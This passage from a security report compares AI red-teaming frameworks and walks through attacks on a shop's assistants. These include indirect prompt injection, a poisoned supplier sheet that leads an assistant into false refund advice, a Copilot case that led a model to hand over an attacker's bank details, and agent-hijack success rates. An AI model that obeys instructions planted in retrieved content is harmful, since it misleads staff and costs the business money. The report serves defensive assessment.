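| 6 | Unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing power or money) | 10 | Impact |
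| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Impact |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | Amplifier |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Amplifier |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Amplifier |

Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection would have missed OWASP's top ten if it had been ranked on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect": companies work so hard to block injections that few successful ones reach the public record. That may be partly true, but the count would also be low if injections were rare. The choice of databases could also explain the low count, because vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in widely installed software and would seldom include an injection against one company's own assistant. Microsoft's engagements and the public competitions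 are better evidence for ranking prompt injection first than the low incident count is.

OWASP ranks improper output handling last, which is harder to reconcile with the red-team engagements. The term means passing a model's output to another program without adequate checks. This risk covers much of two of the three findings NVIDIA considered most significant in October 2025: running model-written code and displaying live links and images. OWASP's ranking averages over many kinds of application and many voters, so a team whose assistant runs code shouldn't leave this risk until last.

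OWASP separates this list from its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025. The LLM list covers a model as one component of an application. The project leads say that once the model can call tools, keep memories and cause effects elsewhere, "the risk moves to the OWASP Agentic Top 10". That list's entries are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain flaws, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. The two lists overlap, because excessive agency, third on the LLM list, is mostly a problem of models with tools. An assessor of the shopping assistant would need both.

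The agentic list rests mainly on expert review, supported by published examples of attacks. Both lists name risks and suggest mitigations, but neither gives a full testing procedure. OWASP has also taken on the Agent Control Standard, which it says extends its guidance to enforcing limits while an agent is running (OWASP, 2026).

Security companies help fund the project. New sponsors in September 2026 included F5 and WitnessAI, which both sell AI security products. In March, OWASP (2026) listed five former sponsors that larger security companies had bought, and said the acquisitions showed how its frameworks had shaped the market. One of the project's publications advises customers how to evaluate vendors of AI red teaming. Vendors know a lot about attacks, so excluding them would probably make the guidance worse. But sponsors have reason to prefer a list that gives a high rank to the risks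 their products address, and the incident data provide a partial check on that.

### Guides that tell testers what to do

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (January 2025) explains how to plan an exercise. It divides the work into evaluating the model, testing the guardrails and other parts of the implementation, examining the surrounding infrastructure, and observing how people and other systems interact with the running application. A manager could use it to check that an engagement covers more than the model. The guide is based on practitioners' advice and existing standards. Because it is broad, testers still have to write most of the individual tests.

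The *AI Testing Guide*, a separate OWASP project first released in November 2025, is more specific. It groups repeatable tests under the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. Each test includes an aim, a method, the result that would indicate a weakness, and possible remedies. For the shopping assistant, testers could start with the test for indirect prompt injection and adapt it to reviews and product titles.

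The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, published its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* in May 2025. It has twelve categories, including control hijacking, knowledge base poisoning, exploitation of several agents at once, and "checker-out-of-the-loop", in which the person or system meant to supervise an agent doesn't receive a warning. For each, it sets out what to test, the steps to take and what to deliver afterwards. It is the most convenient of these documents for writing an agent test plan.

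The guide is based on its contributors' experience, and it doesn't report how often each test finds a flaw. It also isn't independent of OWASP. Volunteers from the OWASP AI Exchange, another OWASP project, helped produce it, and Ken Huang, who led the work, also works on OWASP's scoring system for agents. If both organisations recommend the same test, that is weaker support for the test than if two separate teams had recommended it.

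### MITRE ATLAS: techniques and cases

ATLAS uses the same layout as ATT&CK, with techniques grouped under tactics such as reconnaissance or exfiltration. MITRE also includes possible mitigations and case studies that trace an attack from start to finish. The tactics are similar to the stages in NVIDIA's AI Kill Chain, but ATLAS gives far more detail about the methods used at each stage.

MITRE maintains the catalogue and accepts contributions from companies and researchers. It adds techniques that attackers have used or researchers have shown to work. In 2025 it worked with Zenity to add more techniques against agents. Technique pages carry a maturity label. "Feasible" means research has shown the technique can work, "demonstrated" means testers have used it in a realistic exercise, and "realized" means someone has used it in an actual attack.

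These labels make ATLAS unusually clear about its evidence, but they don't show how often an attack succeeds. A technique qualifies as "realized" after one recorded attack, whether it works once in 1,000 attempts or every time. The case studies also depend on what companies and researchers choose to publish. ATLAS is therefore useful for showing that an attack is plausible and for describing it in terms that other security teams will recognise, but not for determining which attack the shop is most likely to face.

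### NIST: research, and work on agents

NIST's main contribution is a taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), which classifies attacks and defences from the research literature. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life cycle. For generative AI, the goals are to make the system unavailable, damage the integrity of its output, expose private information, or enable misuse.

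NIST staff write the taxonomy with academic and industry researchers, and the agency publishes drafts for comment. The taxonomy defines terms and discusses how well defences work, but doesn't set requirements. An assessor can use it to explain a finding precisely and to find the research behind it. Academic research covers some attacks that few criminals would bother with, so an attack's inclusion in the taxonomy isn't evidence that it is common. Like the red teams, it advises assuming that a prompt injection attack can succeed.

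NIST has also run its own tests, described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from January 2025. NIST used the AgentDojo tasks to attack an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A new attack written for the exercise succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. This supports Ghosh and colleagues' advice to tailor attacks, and is evidence against assessing an agent only with a framework's sample attacks.

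NIST's guidance on agents is newer and less settled. In August 2025, it proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information about securing agents, and in February it announced an initiative on agent standards. Many US organisations already use the catalogue in audits, so controls for agents could have more influence than another list of risks.

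### The frameworks compared

| Framework | What entries rest on | What it contains | What an assessor can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft taxonomy, version 2.0 (June 2026) | Engagements, interviews, internal review and public incidents | Agent failures, scenarios, mitigations | Ask which failures could occur in this agent |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (August 2026) | Votes, with a quarter of the weight from incidents | Ten ranked risks and mitigations | Check coverage, explain priorities to managers |
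| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (December 2025) | Expert review and published examples | Ten agent risks and mitigations | Extend coverage to tools, memory and other agents |
| OWASP GenAI Red Teaming Guide (January 2025) | Practitioners' advice and existing standards | Advice on planning and organising | Plan the engagement |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide (November 2025) | Practitioners' advice and research | Test procedures | Write and repeat individual tests |
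| Cloud Security Alliance guide (May 2025) | Practitioners' advice | Twelve categories with test steps | Write a test plan for an agent |
| MITRE ATLAS (updated regularly) | Recorded attacks, demonstrations and research | Tactics, techniques, mitigations, cases | Describe an attack path, plan detection |
| NIST adversarial machine learning taxonomy (March 2025) | Published research | Definitions, attacks, defences | Explain a finding and trace the research |

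Only Microsoft's taxonomy comes directly from one team's engagements. This gives it evidence that the others lack but also ties it to the products Microsoft chose to test. The OWASP lists draw on many more organisations. For a test plan, the Cloud Security Alliance guide or the AI Testing Guide would save more time than either.

### One finding in four frameworks

Suppose the shop has a second assistant for its support staff. It answers questions using a document store that holds the shop's refund rules and product sheets uploaded by suppliers. A tester with a supplier's account uploads a sheet containing a hostile instruction. When the assistant retrieves the sheet, it follows the instruction in 15 of 50 runs and tells staff to refund every return of that product without checking it.

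| Framework | Closest entries | What it adds | What it omits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft taxonomy | Targeted knowledge base poisoning; cross-domain prompt injection | Weak permissions as a cause | A test procedure and a severity |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Vector and embedding weaknesses; prompt injection | Mitigations and a rank that managers recognise | Which of two very different ranks applies |
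| MITRE ATLAS | RAG poisoning; indirect prompt injection | The order of the attacker's steps and comparable cases | Who should be allowed to write to the store |
| NIST taxonomy | Knowledge base poisoning, as a form of indirect prompt injection | Research on how little text an attacker needs | Test steps for this application |

Bryan and colleagues illustrate knowledge base poisoning with an agent that helps to write performance reviews. An employee who can add feedback to the store submits praise for themselves. This works because the store accepts text from someone who shouldn't be able to write there. The same is true of the supplier's sheet if the shop meant only staff to write refund rules. The whitepaper has a separate entry, cross-domain injection, for a document that contains instructions. The distinction helps with the repair, because filtering out instructions wouldn't stop a supplier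 from stating a false refund rule.

The finding could count under OWASP's list as either prompt injection, ranked first, or a vector and embedding weakness, ranked eighth. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers flaws in how a RAG system stores or retrieves text that let someone inject harmful content or manipulate replies. The shop's developers would probably respond faster to the higher rank, although the flaw is the same. It is better to record both entries and set the priority by the harm, which here is money lost on false refunds.

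ATLAS breaks the attack into steps. The supplier first works out what the assistant indexes, then writes text that a likely question will retrieve and adds it to the indexed data. One ATLAS case study describes a 2024 Zenity exercise against Microsoft 365 Copilot. The researchers sent an email that Copilot retrieved when a user asked for a supplier's bank details, and Copilot gave the user the attacker's account details instead. The case shows the shop's managers that the method has worked on a major product and that payments might be the next target.

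NIST's taxonomy discusses research on how much text an attacker needs, including *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). In that study, adding five malicious texts per target question to a store of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The shop therefore can't rely on the number of its legitimate documents to protect it from the malicious sheet.

The shop most needs to know how often an ordinary question would retrieve the sheet, and none of the four entries includes that figure. The tester could estimate it by asking the assistant 200 typical staff questions and checking the retrieval records. If ten questions retrieved the sheet and the instruction then worked 30% of the time, about 1.5% of typical questions would produce the false advice. The shop also has to decide whether suppliers need to write to this store. If they do, it could keep refund rules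 in a separate store and answer refund questions from that store alone.

### Overlapping names and ticked boxes

The example also shows that frameworks use different names for similar problems. Microsoft, the Cloud Security Alliance and NIST all use "knowledge base poisoning" in some form, ATLAS uses "RAG poisoning", and OWASP puts much of the same problem under "vector and embedding weaknesses". Similar terms can also differ in scope. Microsoft's "goal hijacking" applies when an attacker redirects an agent without fully taking it over, while OWASP's "agent goal hijack" is broader. Even within Microsoft's taxonomy, a hostile tool description could count as either supply chain compromise or MCP and plugin abuse. Counts of findings by category could therefore differ between reports only because the reports label the same problems differently.

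OWASP has tried to connect the vocabularies. According to SC Media coverage produced with OWASP, the 2026 LLM list maps its entries to nine outside frameworks. OWASP's separate Industry Framework Crosswalk links its guidance to security, risk and compliance standards. These mappings save assessors time, but they are expert judgements and don't test whether the frameworks agree in practice. One simple test would be to give several assessors 30 anonymised findings and see how often they chose the same entries. If assessors using the same framework often disagreed, mapping it to another would be of little use.

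Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* says that security teams use the list as a coverage checklist for threat modelling and red teaming. That is reasonable if they use it to decide what to investigate, but a ticked category doesn't show that the application is safe. The shop could tick "prompt injection" after typing 50 attacks into the chat window, without testing one placed in a review. Teams can make this mistake with every framework here, because the categories name types of failure, while the danger depends on the route an attack takes through a particular application.

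Microsoft warns that its taxonomy is "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". In the same announcement, it tells red teams to treat all seven new categories as mandatory, although visual attacks on computer-use agents are irrelevant to an agent that takes no screen input. A better rule would be to require a written reason for skipping a category. For the shopping assistant, "does not operate a graphical interface" would be a sufficient reason, but "the model is trained to resist" would not.

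Evidence that the frameworks make applications safer is much weaker than evidence that people read them. OWASP reports more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 list in its first 48 hours, and over 30,000 members on LinkedIn. Neither figure shows whether readers changed anything. Comparing incident counts at companies that do and don't use a framework would be misleading, because careful companies are more likely to adopt one and may also detect more attacks. A trial could avoid this problem by randomly giving some development teams a framework before all the teams design similar applications, then having testers attack every application without knowing which teams had the framework.
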